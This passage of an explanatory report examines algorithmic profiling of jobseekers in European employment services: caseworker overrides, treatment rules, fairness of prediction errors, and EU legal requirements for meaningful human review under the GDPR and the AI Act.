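The differences between men and women were smaller. Under the tool, slightly more women than men would have gone on programmes, and under the caseworkers it was the other way round. Caseworkers also widened the small gap between older and younger people.

### How far the findings extend

The study covers a single year, and half of the decisions came within about two weeks of registration. Rambjer left out people under 25, people in special programmes because of earlier long-term unemployment, and everyone local offices handled. Many people at the highest risk are in these groups. A caseworker who meets them in person might learn more information that the tool lacks than one who has a first conversation on a screen with a newly unemployed 35-year-old.

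Rambjer also defined success more narrowly than the tool did. She counted people as employed only if they earned at least about 17,800 kronor a month, three quarters of the minimum wage in retail, whereas the tool's score included part-time work. She reports that the finding about risk holds with other definitions of employment. But training courses may take longer than a year to help people find work, which matters most for the 10,953 people whom caseworkers moved into intensive support.

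The agency did not record every decision directly, so Rambjer inferred many of them from whether a person started a programme within three months. Someone sent on a course may count as left to search alone if he found a job before the course began. Someone left to search alone counts as sent on a course if he was still unemployed two months later and then started one. Both errors would make the caseworkers' choices look better than they were, so they can't explain why the caseworkers did worse than the tool.

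Rambjer wrote the draft to apply for academic jobs, and its contradictions show that it still needed checking. Most of these contradictions don't affect the main results. The loss in employment at six months comes from a simpler comparison than the one that uses linear extrapolation, and the two agree in direction. But the evidence on why caseworkers did worse is much weaker, and redesigning an agency's rules around it would be risky.

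The new tool might change the result in either direction. Careless overrides do more harm if the tool is more accurate, but seeing which factors mattered most may help caseworkers decide which recommendations to override. Rambjer plans to extend the study to later decisions and a longer follow-up, which would let her compare overrides under the two tools.

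## What better accuracy does not settle

Sweden's employment service reports that its tool became more accurate when it replaced the model in 2023. Even if the gain is real, the service still has to choose a programme for each person it picks out and decide whether to spend extra money on the model or on caseworkers. The remaining mistakes will also affect some groups more than others.

### From a better forecast to better help

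A risk score identifies people who may need help, but it doesn't show which help would work. Suppose Anna and Omar both have a 46 per cent risk of staying unemployed for a year, and the agency has one place on a computer course and one on a language course. This table uses invented chances of finding work.

| | Without a course | With the computer course | With the language course |
|---|---|---|---|
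| Anna | 54% | 66% | 54% |
| Omar | 54% | 58% | 64% |

If Anna takes the computer course and Omar the language course, their average chance is 65 per cent. If they swap courses, it is 56 per cent, and if the agency assigns the courses by coin toss, it is 60.5 per cent on average. Even a perfect forecast of risk can't help the agency choose, because Anna and Omar have the same risk.

A statistical treatment rule is meant for this choice. It uses the records of earlier participants to estimate each person's chance of finding work under each programme, then assigns the available places so that as many people as possible find work.

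Lechner and Smith (2007), in *What is the value added by caseworkers?*, compared such rules with the choices that Swiss caseworkers made in 1998. They estimated the effects by matching similar people who had taken different programmes. The caseworkers' choices led to roughly the same employment rate as random allocation would have. The statistical rules did substantially better, even within the limits on programme places.

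The caseworkers may not have known which programme would help whom, or may not have been free to act on what they knew. Lechner and Smith suggest that strict federal minimums for participation in each programme could have distorted local decisions. A caseworker who has to fill a course may send whoever is available, and neither a better forecast nor better judgement would change that.

The advantage of the rules is an estimate, since no office in the study used them. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the records explain why people ended up in different programmes. When Behncke and colleagues gave Swiss caseworkers similar estimates in 2005, the caseworkers' choices did not change, so that trial could not confirm the advantage either.

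*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) cites studies from Switzerland, Belgium and Germany in which agencies assigned people to programmes no better than at random. It also reports a simulation using the records of people who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. In its estimates, vocational training and computer courses each lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points, and language courses lowered it by about 5. Job search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points, although job search programmes were by far the most common.

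The simulation then filled the existing places in two orders. One put the people at highest risk first, as in Flanders. The other put people at medium risk first, as Austria proposed on the grounds that programmes do little for those with very good or very bad prospects. When each person got the best programme still available, long-term unemployment was 38.6 per cent under both orders. Assigning programmes at random instead raised it by about 1.5 percentage points under either order. The choice of programme therefore affected overall long-term unemployment more than the choice between these two orders did.

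The 1.5-point figure may be too high. The simulation seems to pick the programme with the largest estimated effect and then use the same estimates to measure the result, so some overestimates would count as gains. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for the uncertainty in these estimates.

The tie between the two orders is also indirect evidence on whether people at higher risk gain more. Putting them first should have produced a worse total if programmes were useless for them, and a better one if they gained far more than everyone else. Other evidence of benefits for people at high risk is more favourable. Early integration agreements in Germany helped people with poor prospects into work, and the earlier studies that Rambjer cites generally find larger gains at higher risk. Together these results give an agency little reason to withhold help from the people at highest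 risk, but they don't show that it can use risk in place of an estimate of how much people would gain.

Overrides could improve the match between people and programmes, because a caseworker may know that a particular course is badly taught or that a jobseeker can't attend in the evenings. But the Swiss caseworkers' choices did no better than chance on average, and overrides in Sweden seem to have lowered employment over six months.

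Self-assessments are limited in a different way, because the surveys asked people about their chances of finding work, not about what would improve them. An agency could ask Anna for her chance of finding work with and without the computer course, and treat the difference as her estimate of the gain. Her optimism would cancel out if it raised both answers equally, but she might exaggerate the value of a course she wants for other reasons. Nobody seems to have tested whether such answers predict who gains from a course.

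### A better model or more places

An agency can reach more of the people at risk by predicting better or by seeing more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* compares the two with a simple model. The agency wants to reach the fraction β of jobseekers with the worst outcomes, and it has places for a fraction α. If outcomes and prediction errors both follow a normal distribution, the share of the worst-off group that it reaches is

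V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ converts each fraction into a cutoff on the normal curve. Φ₂ is the chance that a person falls below both cutoffs, meaning that they are in the worst-off group and the agency picks them. This chance depends on the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is the square root of R-squared. Dividing it by β gives the share of the worst-off group that the agency reaches.

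The figures below come from applying this formula to an agency that wants to reach the worst-off 15 per cent.

| Places, as a share of jobseekers | R-squared | Share of the worst-off group reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 | 32.1% |
| 25% | 0.15 | 46.9% |
| 15% | 0.25 | 38.5% |

Ten more places per 100 jobseekers add 14.8 percentage points, while raising R-squared by 0.10 adds 6.4. The ratio of the two gains, about 2.3, is the prediction-access ratio. The agency should buy the places if they cost less than 2.3 times as much as improving the model, and otherwise improve the model.

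*The Value of Prediction* proves that, for small equal steps, this ratio is at least 1 across the range in which most agencies operate: an R-squared between 0.15 and 0.85, a worst-off group of 3 to 50 per cent, and no more places than people in that group. Prediction has its largest effect at the two extremes. If the agency knows almost nothing, even a weak forecast is much better than a lottery. If its forecast is nearly perfect and it has exactly as many places as people at risk, only the few remaining ranking errors keep it from reaching all of them.

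A ratio above 1 doesn't make places the better purchase, because 0.10 of R-squared and ten places per 100 people are not comparable amounts. An agency with enough money can always hire staff, but it may be unable to raise R-squared by 0.10 at any price. Mueller and Spinnewijn's main model reached an R-squared of only 0.136, even with Sweden's detailed registers. Small improvements can be very cheap, however, and an agency may pay for them only once, whereas it pays caseworkers every year.

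The German records show how many places an agency needs when its predictions are imperfect. A gradient boosting model was trained on people who registered in 2010 and 2011 and tested on those who registered in 2015. It predicted how many days each spell would last, with an R-squared of 0.15. Using this model, an agency with places for 10 or 25 per cent of jobseekers would have reached about the same shares of the long-term unemployed as with the gradient boosting model that Bach and colleagues tested. To reach three quarters of the long-term unemployed, it would have needed places for about 40 per cent of all jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the share who become long-term unemployed. Out of 1,000 jobseekers, it would have had to see about 400 to reach some 112 of the roughly 150 who become long-term unemployed.

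A single decision tree with four levels of questions reached between 1 and 8 per cent fewer of the people at risk than the gradient boosting model. The tree fits on one sheet of paper, and an agency could make up the difference by offering a few more places. Caseworkers might also override such a tree more sensibly because they can see what it leaves out, but the study did not test this.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* examined which data are worth adding. It divided the German records into basic personal details, status in the six weeks before registration, the last job, employment history, and past dealings with the employment agency, including earlier unemployment, benefits and programmes. The data on past dealings with the agency accounted for most of the improvement in prediction. The study then assumed that each group of data cost as much as places for another 5 per cent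 of jobseekers, and found that an agency with a growing budget should first buy the most informative data and then spend mostly on places. The costs are invented for illustration, so the order of spending is much less certain than the finding about which data predict best.

The study does not establish whether questionnaires would be worth their cost. The German survey by Berg and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Adding jobseekers' own estimates of their chances to the model's scores raised R-squared from 0.134 to 0.174. If R-squared rose by the same 0.04 at the agency in the table, the agency would reach 34.8 per cent of the worst-off group with its existing places, up from 32.1. Adding about 16 places for every 1,000 jobseekers would have the same effect. One question on an online form surely takes less staff time than 16 interviews, so asking it looks worthwhile. But the survey used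 a different outcome, and respondents' answers had no consequences for them.

Reviewing scores takes staff time away from helping jobseekers. If caseworkers spent ten minutes checking each of 300 recommendations, they would use the time of 60 first meetings of 50 minutes. The review would have to improve decisions enough to make up for the loss of those meetings. None of the studies of overrides seems to have measured the staff time that reviews take.

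Both papers treat all places as equal, but results depend a lot on who provides the help. In some Austrian offices, a jobseeker's month of birth determines which caseworker she gets, so differences between caseworkers' results are unlikely to come from differences between their jobseekers. Ziegler (2025) used this in *How Do Caseworkers Affect Job Search Outcomes?* to show that better-performing caseworkers improve their jobseekers' results. Training caseworkers may therefore be a better use of money than a more accurate model or more appointments, although neither paper includes that option.

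The best way to spend the money also depends on the agency's goal. In their German calculations, both papers count how many people at risk the agency reaches. By that measure, a false alarm does harm only by taking up a place, and someone who will be unemployed for three years counts the same as someone who will be unemployed for thirteen months. *On the Meta-Design* compares two goals for a simulated programme of cash transfers in Ethiopia, using the same households and costs for both. When success meant the number of poor households reached, the programme needed to expand its data and coverage together as its budget grew. When a transfer counted for more the poorer the household was, much of the early budget was best spent on data collection.

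### Who bears the errors

Desiere and Struyven (2020) studied the errors of the Flemish model in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* summarises their finding that the model wrongly classified migrants, disabled people and older people as high-risk more often than others. The model was more accurate than a simple rule but also more unequal, and inequality rose with accuracy. Desiere and Struyven measured inequality as the ratio of one group's false positive rate to another's. A stricter threshold reduced inequality because members of minority groups then made up a smaller share of those flagged.

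The Flemish model did not use the sensitive characteristics directly, but it used other inputs that are closely related to them, such as language skills. Leaving out a characteristic may not equalise the errors. Suppose a model uses only whether someone has a long gap in their work history. Among both settled residents and recent arrivals, people with a gap have a 60 per cent risk of long-term unemployment and everyone else has a 10 per cent risk. The agency flags everyone with a gap.

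| Per 100 people | Settled residents | Recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Have a gap and are flagged | 20 | 50 |
| Flagged but found work | 8 | 20 |
| Not flagged but stayed unemployed | 8 | 5 |
| False positive rate | 8 of 80, or 10% | 20 of 65, or 31% |
| Share of the long-term unemployed missed | 8 of 20, or 40% | 5 of 35, or 14% |

The model does not use information about where people come from, and the risks it predicts are exactly right for both groups. Among people who would have found work, recent arrivals are still three times as likely as settled residents to be flagged unnecessarily, simply because more of them have gaps. Among people who stay unemployed, settled residents are almost three times as likely as recent arrivals not to be flagged. To equalise these rates, the agency would usually have to make the predictions worse or set different thresholds for the two groups, which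 means using the characteristic it left out.

The table also shows that who loses more from the errors depends on what a flag leads to. Settled residents lose more if it brings useful help, and recent arrivals lose more if it brings extra monitoring and compulsory appointments. Slides from *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services* make the same point about the Flemish model, and add that it matters whether the model makes the decision or supports a caseworker.

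The German results differ in direction. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Kern, Bach and colleagues compared what share of each group their models would select, again without gender or nationality as inputs. These are the results for gradient boosting, in percentage points.

| Spells counted | Women compared with men | Non-Germans compared with Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Actually lasted over a year | +1 | −2 |
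| Top 10 per cent of scores | +3 | −6 |
| Top 25 per cent of scores | +7 | −12 |
| Middle 50 per cent of scores | −3 | +23 |

Non-Germans were slightly less likely than Germans to stay unemployed for over a year, but much less likely to be in the top quarter of scores. The threshold makes the difference larger because it selects only people with the highest scores, whereas long unemployment depends partly on luck and so occurs at every level of risk. A modest difference in risk can therefore become a large difference in who gets help.

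If the agency helped people with middling scores instead, as under the Austrian proposal, non-Germans would be 23 percentage points more likely than Germans to qualify. The model and its accuracy in ranking people would not change. Among people with a high school diploma, the gap would be 19 points.

These figures show who would get help, but not who would get it wrongly, because Kern and colleagues chose measures that do not depend on prediction errors. Their data may also understate non-Germans' risk. If non-Germans more often stop reporting to the agency because they leave the country, the model will learn to treat emigration as success, but the study didn't measure whether this happens.

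More accurate predictions are not necessarily less equal. When Achterhold re-tested the Austrian model, it tended to put women wrongly in the group with good prospects, which gets less support. Most methods of correcting bias made the model fairer without making it less accurate. An agency may also want some inequality in its predictions. German law requires employment support to improve women's chances to remove existing disadvantages, and Kern and colleagues suggest that an agency could therefore accept higher risk scores for women.

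Adding jobseekers' own estimates could create new errors of this kind. In the survey by Berg and colleagues, younger jobseekers overestimated their chances more than older ones did. A model that uses these estimates can correct for this difference if it also includes age. If the agency removes age to avoid discrimination, the model has to apply much the same correction to everyone. It may then overestimate younger people's chances, and the agency may deny some of them help. Berg and colleagues measured the difference in optimism, but nobody has checked whether removing age would affect who gets help in this way.

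### Fair predictions and fair outcomes

Even if an agency equalises its prediction errors across groups, it may not make unemployment more equal. Zezulka and Genin argue that the usual fairness tests are applied at the wrong moment, to predictions for people in the training data, before the agency has used the model to help anyone. Once the agency uses the model, different people get programmes, and some who would have stayed unemployed find work. The agency should therefore compare unemployment before it introduces the model with the unemployment it expects afterwards.

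This can be estimated in advance. For women, for example, the expected rate is

sum over all types of women and all programmes of: share of women who are of this type × chance that the new policy gives them this programme × their risk of long-term unemployment with it

The agency can estimate the first and last parts from existing records. The middle part comes from the proposed policy.

In the Swiss records, 43.6 per cent of women and 39.7 per cent of men became long-term unemployed. Zezulka and Genin tried an ordinary risk model and two versions with a fairness requirement. One version required similar predictions for men and women overall (statistical parity). The other required similar true positive rates (equal opportunity), because the ordinary model's rate was 17.4 percentage points higher for women. All three classified 64 to 65 per cent of people correctly, so comparing their accuracy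 would not show how differently they would affect unemployment. The results below assume that the people at highest risk are assigned to programmes first and get the best one available.

| | Women | Men | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rates | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Ordinary model | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Ordinary model, five times as many places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
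| Equal opportunity, five times as many places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The ordinary model failed the fairness tests but narrowed the gap between men and women, because women's higher scores got them more of the places on effective courses. The equal-opportunity requirement brought women's scores closer to men's, which underestimated women's risk. Men and women then got roughly equal numbers of places, and the gap stayed about the same. The gap was also wider under statistical parity than under the ordinary model.

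With the existing number of places, the two policies differ by only half a point for women and by less for men, and errors in the estimated effects could easily be that large. The differences are larger with five times as many places, but simulating that expansion requires stronger assumptions. The simulation assumes that a course works just as well after it expands fivefold, which it won't if some participants find work only by getting jobs that other jobseekers would have taken. The estimates also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of programme and the outcome. The claim that fairness requirements would widen the gap depends on these numbers, although the argument that agencies should forecast outcomes does not.

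It can also be reasonable to pursue aims other than a smaller gap between men and women. A man with the same prospects as a woman might object if the average for women got her a place before him. This could happen because the ordinary model used gender as an input. Zezulka and Genin accept that there is no single correct measure of inequality and argue only that an agency should forecast the measures that matter before it acts.

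In the simulation, caseworkers either always find the best available programme or choose at random. They cannot override the order of priority, so the simulation cannot show whether overrides would narrow or widen the gap. In Sweden, caseworkers made immigrants' and natives' access to programmes almost equal, but whether this made employment more or less equal is still unknown.

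## When human review counts as real in law

An agency in the European Union needs a specific legal justification to let a model make an important decision alone. It usually doesn't need one if a caseworker makes the decision with the model's advice. The right to override the model can therefore determine whether a profiling tool is lawful, provided that the caseworker really makes the decision.

### The rule against purely automated decisions

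Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data.

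An employment service has no such contract with jobseekers, and it can hardly rely on their consent. Scott, Wang and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* that people in Poland formally had to agree to profiling, but those who refused lost their unemployed status and with it their access to public healthcare. The remaining option is a law that authorises the decisions.

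An agency can't avoid Article 22 by having an official click "confirm". Europe's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines from 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to some scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people would be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the bank's decision and the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had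 calculated the score.

### A caseworker who rarely overrides

The SCHUFA test of whether a decision draws strongly on a score applies as naturally to a caseworker as to a bank. The case involved two companies, however, whereas an employment service usually calculates the score and makes the decision itself. One could argue that the gap in legal protection doesn't exist there, because a jobseeker can put all her questions to the same agency.

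A low override rate is evidence, but not proof, that decisions draw strongly on the score. In Poland, staff accepted 99.4 per cent of the automatic profiles, and Scott and colleagues conclude that the system was almost automated. But in principle, counsellors could have assessed everyone carefully and agreed with nearly every profile.

A court that looks only at the average override rate may also conclude that caseworkers have real discretion when some of the tool's recommendations are in practice final. In Rambjer's Swedish data, the overall override rate was 13.5 per cent. When the tool recommended job search assistance from a private company, caseworkers chose something else for 68 per cent of people. In the 124,295 decisions where it didn't recommend this help, nobody got it, though Rambjer inferred many decisions from later programme starts, so her data may miss a few exceptions.

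*Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the Swedish service's decision letters, helps explain the difference. Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to override a "no", and interviews showed that some were reluctant to ask because the committee rarely allowed exceptions. A caseworker who can only ask someone else to change a result doesn't have the authority that the European guidelines require, although the committee might have it.

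The legal risk may be greatest where no caseworker is involved. If Anna's low risk score leaves her without a scheduled interview for six months, as under the Dutch arrangement, nobody has confirmed or overridden the score. Article 22 would apply if the delay affects her significantly. A court might find the effect significant because early help could get her back to work sooner, or too small because she has online services and a guaranteed later meeting.

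### The Austrian case

Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned to introduce its profiling tool nationwide in 2021. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) describe the model in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. The model forecast each person's chance of spending at least 90 days in unsubsidised work within seven months and, separately, their chance of spending at least 180 days in such work within two years.

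| Group | Forecast | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High prospects | Short-term chance of at least 66% | Little, because they should find work alone |
| Medium prospects | Everyone else | Most of the expensive programmes |
| Low prospects | Long-term chance below 25% | Cheaper counselling and stabilisation |

If Anna had a short-term chance of 54 per cent and a long-term chance of 26 per cent, she would be in the middle group. If her long-term chance were two percentage points lower, she would be in the bottom group.

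Advisers were to have the final say on support, and the AMS described the tool as a second opinion for them to review before deciding. Allhutter and colleagues feared that it could become the first opinion, especially because counselling sessions lasted only ten minutes in some places. Scott and colleagues add that jobseekers had no right to question or appeal the group they were assigned to. An adviser who disagreed could help Anna, but if the adviser didn't notice a mistake, Anna had no formal way to have her case reviewed.

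In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the AMS from using the tool as of January 2021 unless it had a proper legal basis. The authority found that existing law did not specifically allow this kind of profiling. It also thought that advisers might routinely adopt the computed result, whatever their instructions.

The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. The court considered the existing law sufficient and held that Article 22 did not apply because advisers made the final decision. In its view, the possibility that some advisers would follow the tool uncritically did not make the decisions automated.

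The data protection authority then took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, which set aside the lower court's judgment on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. An adviser's formal right to decide was no longer enough to rule out an automated decision. Assigning a jobseeker to a computed group could itself be an automated decision if the choice of support relied heavily on that group. The judges sent the case back to the lower court to examine how much the advisers' decisions would depend on the group.

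This is hard to establish for a tool that had only been through a test phase. Training materials and written instructions show how the AMS wanted advisers to behave, and it could presumably meet any demand for better instructions by rewriting them. A pilot would give better evidence if advisers recorded their own assessment before seeing which group the tool had assigned, as caseworkers in Fribourg did, and had as little time for each jobseeker as in normal work.

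### The inspection in Sweden

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, announced in November 2026 that it would inspect the statistical tool of the country's employment service. Caseworkers use this tool to decide who should join Rusta och matcha ("Prepare and match"), the programme in which private companies provide job search assistance. The union magazine Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) lists five questions:

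1. Is the use of the tool lawful?
2. Is it necessary?
3. How does the tool work?
4. Does it involve automated decision-making?
5. Has the service told registered jobseekers how it uses their personal data?

Six people from IMY planned to spend a full day with the service's staff on 24 November. According to Dagens PS's *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas*, IMY wanted a live demonstration and asked for technicians, lawyers and managers to attend. It also planned to interview caseworkers online in the following weeks. These interviews are probably the best chance to learn whether caseworkers really review the results, because they know better than managers how the rules are applied when many people are waiting.

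The inspection also covers data minimisation, the principle that an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. An extra input might make the ranking slightly more accurate, but the agency has to show that this improvement makes it necessary to use everyone's data.

Arbetsförmedlingen's web page for jobseekers, *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, lists 19 kinds of information, including country of birth, gender, disability, postcode and unemployment insurance fund. It gives "public interests" and "exercise of official authority" as the legal bases for profiling. These can justify processing personal data in general, but they are not among Article 22's exceptions. If IMY concludes that the tool makes decisions, Arbetsförmedlingen will also need a law that authorises those decisions and contains suitable safeguards.

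The government has been considering a proposal for a new law on labour market policy, but the law may not settle this. It would apply only to "labour market policy activities" and allow data use only for those activities, without defining the term. In *Yttrande över Ny reglering för den arbetsmarknadspolitiska verksamheten (SOU 2025:74)*, IMY asks for a clearer definition of both the law's scope and the permitted purposes.

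IMY opened the inspection after media reports and tips from the public. The newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that jobseekers are not allowed to know that the service has profiled them, that lawyers resigned in protest, and that caseworkers do not understand the tool. The first allegation can't be true of the tool in general, because Arbetsförmedlingen publicly explains that it profiles people when they register. But Anna can't learn from a general web page how the tool affected her own case. Lund (2026), in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*, reports that Linn Sandmark, a head of unit at IMY, emphasised in the press release that jobseekers should understand how the service uses their data when AI plays a part in such important matters.

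As of 9 November 2026, IMY had not decided any of the five questions. Dagens PS expects a formal decision, with demands for changes if IMY finds shortcomings, but an inspection can end without answering the legal question. In June 2025, IMY began examining how Sweden's social insurance agency selected parents for benefit checks. The agency stopped using its fraud-flagging model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, and IMY closed the case in its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*.

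### Whether a jobseeker can contest the result

To challenge a decision, Anna needs to know which facts led to it and what would have changed it. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* examines the letters that the Swedish service sent about Prepare and Match. The letters concern the tool that the service replaced in 2023.

The computer generated the reasons from a template, and the service told caseworkers not to edit them. In a typical letter, the service tells the jobseeker that it has compared her information with statistics to assess how near she is to the job market. It then names four factors that contributed most, such as how long she has been unemployed and where she lives. But it doesn't give their values or explain whether each one brought her closer to the job market or further from it.

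People who were turned down got a written explanation only if they asked for one. The explanation stated whether they were too near the job market or too far from it, but not how far they were from the threshold. The service also adjusted the thresholds to keep enrolment in line with its targets and budget. Someone could therefore have lost a place because the threshold moved, and then read that she was "too far away" even though her own situation had not changed.

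Even the list of factors could mislead. The template always put the length of unemployment first, however much it mattered in the case. The software chose the other factors by fitting a simpler model that approximates the tool's forecasts for similar people, and such methods can give different explanations of the same forecast. These explanations also cover only the estimated chance of finding work, not how the service combined that chance with time out of work.

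The study gives the example of a 50-year-old with a 40 per cent chance of finding work. The tool classes him as too near to the job market because he has been unemployed for only two weeks. If his age greatly lowered his estimated chance, the letter will list it as a reason, and he will naturally conclude that being 50 brought him closer to work, when it did the opposite.

A public authority can give reasons that a person can dispute. In one letter, Sweden's social insurance agency explains to a woman that she has worked 24 hours a week since January, that this is more than half-time, and that she therefore can't get half disability compensation. She can reply that the hours are wrong, or that the agency has misjudged what they show about her ability to work. Anna can't object to "city of residence" in the same way, because she doesn't know what the service concluded from it.

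Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024) assessed the same Swedish tool in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*. They attribute its lack of transparency partly to the neural network, whose calculations people struggle to follow, and partly to managers' limited technical understanding. If managers don't understand the tool, rewriting the letters can't fully solve the problem.

Some improvements would be simple. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* suggests telling jobseekers their estimated need for support on a scale from 0 to 10, and the range in which the service offers the programme. A website could also let them change an input, such as their education or address, and see the new result. In February 2025, the Court of Justice endorsed a similar explanation in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When Article 22 applies, people can demand an intelligible account of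 how the organisation used their data, and it may be enough to tell them how different data would have changed the result.

Anna therefore has a right to that explanation only if the decision was automated. If the agency convinces a court that her caseworker really made the decision, she loses this right but keeps her ordinary right to see her data and any rights under national administrative law.

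In Sweden, those ordinary rights have not worked well either. In June 2026, the parliamentary ombudsman (JO) severely criticised the employment service for producing two versions of the same decision, one sent to the jobseeker and one kept in the service's system (*Arbetsförmedlingen får mycket allvarlig kritik för myndighetens arbetssätt*, 2026). The versions could differ in the conditions, payments and legal rules they stated. The practice dates from before 2000 and also covered referrals to labour market programmes.

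Anyone who asked the service for a copy of such a decision got the internal version, with no warning that another existed. In some cases, the service never told people the full content of the decision. Jobseekers who want to contest a result and inspectors both need to know which document contains the decision, so the ombudsman's criticism matters here even though it is not about the profiling tool. The service had also repeatedly sent the ombudsman internal versions without mentioning that jobseekers had received different ones, so IMY has good reason to interview caseworkers as well as ask for documents.

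### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Two headings in its list of high-risk uses could cover profiling tools.

When an employment service estimates Anna's risk of long-term unemployment, the heading on public services fits better than the one on employment. The public services heading covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The employment heading mainly covers recruitment, such as filtering job applications, and the management of people who already have jobs, and the service is doing neither.

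A tool that decides who can join a training programme probably falls under this heading, if courts regard the programme as an essential service. The case is weaker for Flanders, where the score mostly helps decide whom to call first. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. The Swedish service would struggle to use that exemption, since it describes its assessment as profiling.

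The Act does not cover systems that only execute rules written by people, so Catalonia's points, which officials set by judgement, would probably not count as AI. The Act would regulate a random forest, even though the one tested predicted unemployment much better than the points did.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any case, or stop the system. Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

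These requirements are more concrete than Article 22, and Sweden's original tool would have had difficulty meeting them. Caseworkers saw a ranked list of ten factors alongside the recommendation, but not the score, so they couldn't tell how close someone was to the threshold. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, officials found it difficult to understand the basis for particular decisions. A service would be much more likely to meet the requirements if it showed caseworkers the score, how each factor affected it and the model's typical errors, and let them change the result without a committee's approval.

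The Act also addresses the explanation that Anna might lose under data protection law. Article 86 entitles people to a meaningful explanation when an agency bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision affects them significantly. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if the decision is not fully automated.

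The oversight requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, provided they did not significantly change the design. Until the requirements apply, jobseekers' main protection is data protection law, together with national rules on administration and discrimination.

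### Whether mandatory oversight protects anyone

Requiring human review may make matters worse, according to Ben Green (2022). In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They accept bad advice, reject good advice, and don't reliably notice when a system is wrong or unfair.

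If that is right, the requirement gives agencies a reason to introduce tools that nobody should use. A government can answer every objection to a model's accuracy by pointing to the caseworker who has the final say. When something goes wrong, it can blame her, although she didn't choose the model, set the threshold or decide how much time she had for each person.

Research on employment services supports much of this. Swiss caseworkers ignored programme recommendations, and overrides by Swedish caseworkers seem to have lowered employment over six months. Legally, frequent overrides help an agency prove that its caseworkers really decide, even if the overrides make the decisions worse.

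Defenders of human review can reply that these studies measured averages, whereas the right to review exists for individuals. Swedish caseworkers were usually right to turn down job search assistance for people who already had some work or a job lined up. A caseworker can also correct a wrong entry or apply an eligibility rule that the developers left out. The child-protection trial in Colorado suggests that officials can use a score well if they have information that the model lacks and time to discuss the case.

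The 13 unemployed migrants who took part in a workshop in Berlin valued human contact and genuine guidance from caseworkers, and wanted the service to see them as whole people. They did not object to profiling that led to better guidance, but they objected to using it to deny them support. The group was small and all of them were already on a training course, but their answers suggest that a caseworker who merely checks a score wouldn't give jobseekers much of what they want. Scott and colleagues conclude that small adjustments to the tools will not be enough and that employment services need to change their role.

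Review is more likely to protect people if it starts with an objection from the jobseeker. A caseworker who has to confirm 300 recommendations has no particular reason to doubt any of them. If Anna reports that her old employer is rehiring in March, or that the long gap in her record is a mistake, the caseworker knows what to check. This works only if Anna knows about the decision and understands it, and if the caseworker can change it. The people who most need a review may be the least likely to ask for one, so the agency would still have to check a random sample of the other cases.

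Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm. He doesn't propose removing people from these decisions. Under his proposal, Sweden would have had to test caseworkers and the tool together in a pilot before the 2020 launch. The first estimate of how overrides affected employment appeared in Rambjer's 2025 draft, two years after the service had replaced the tool.
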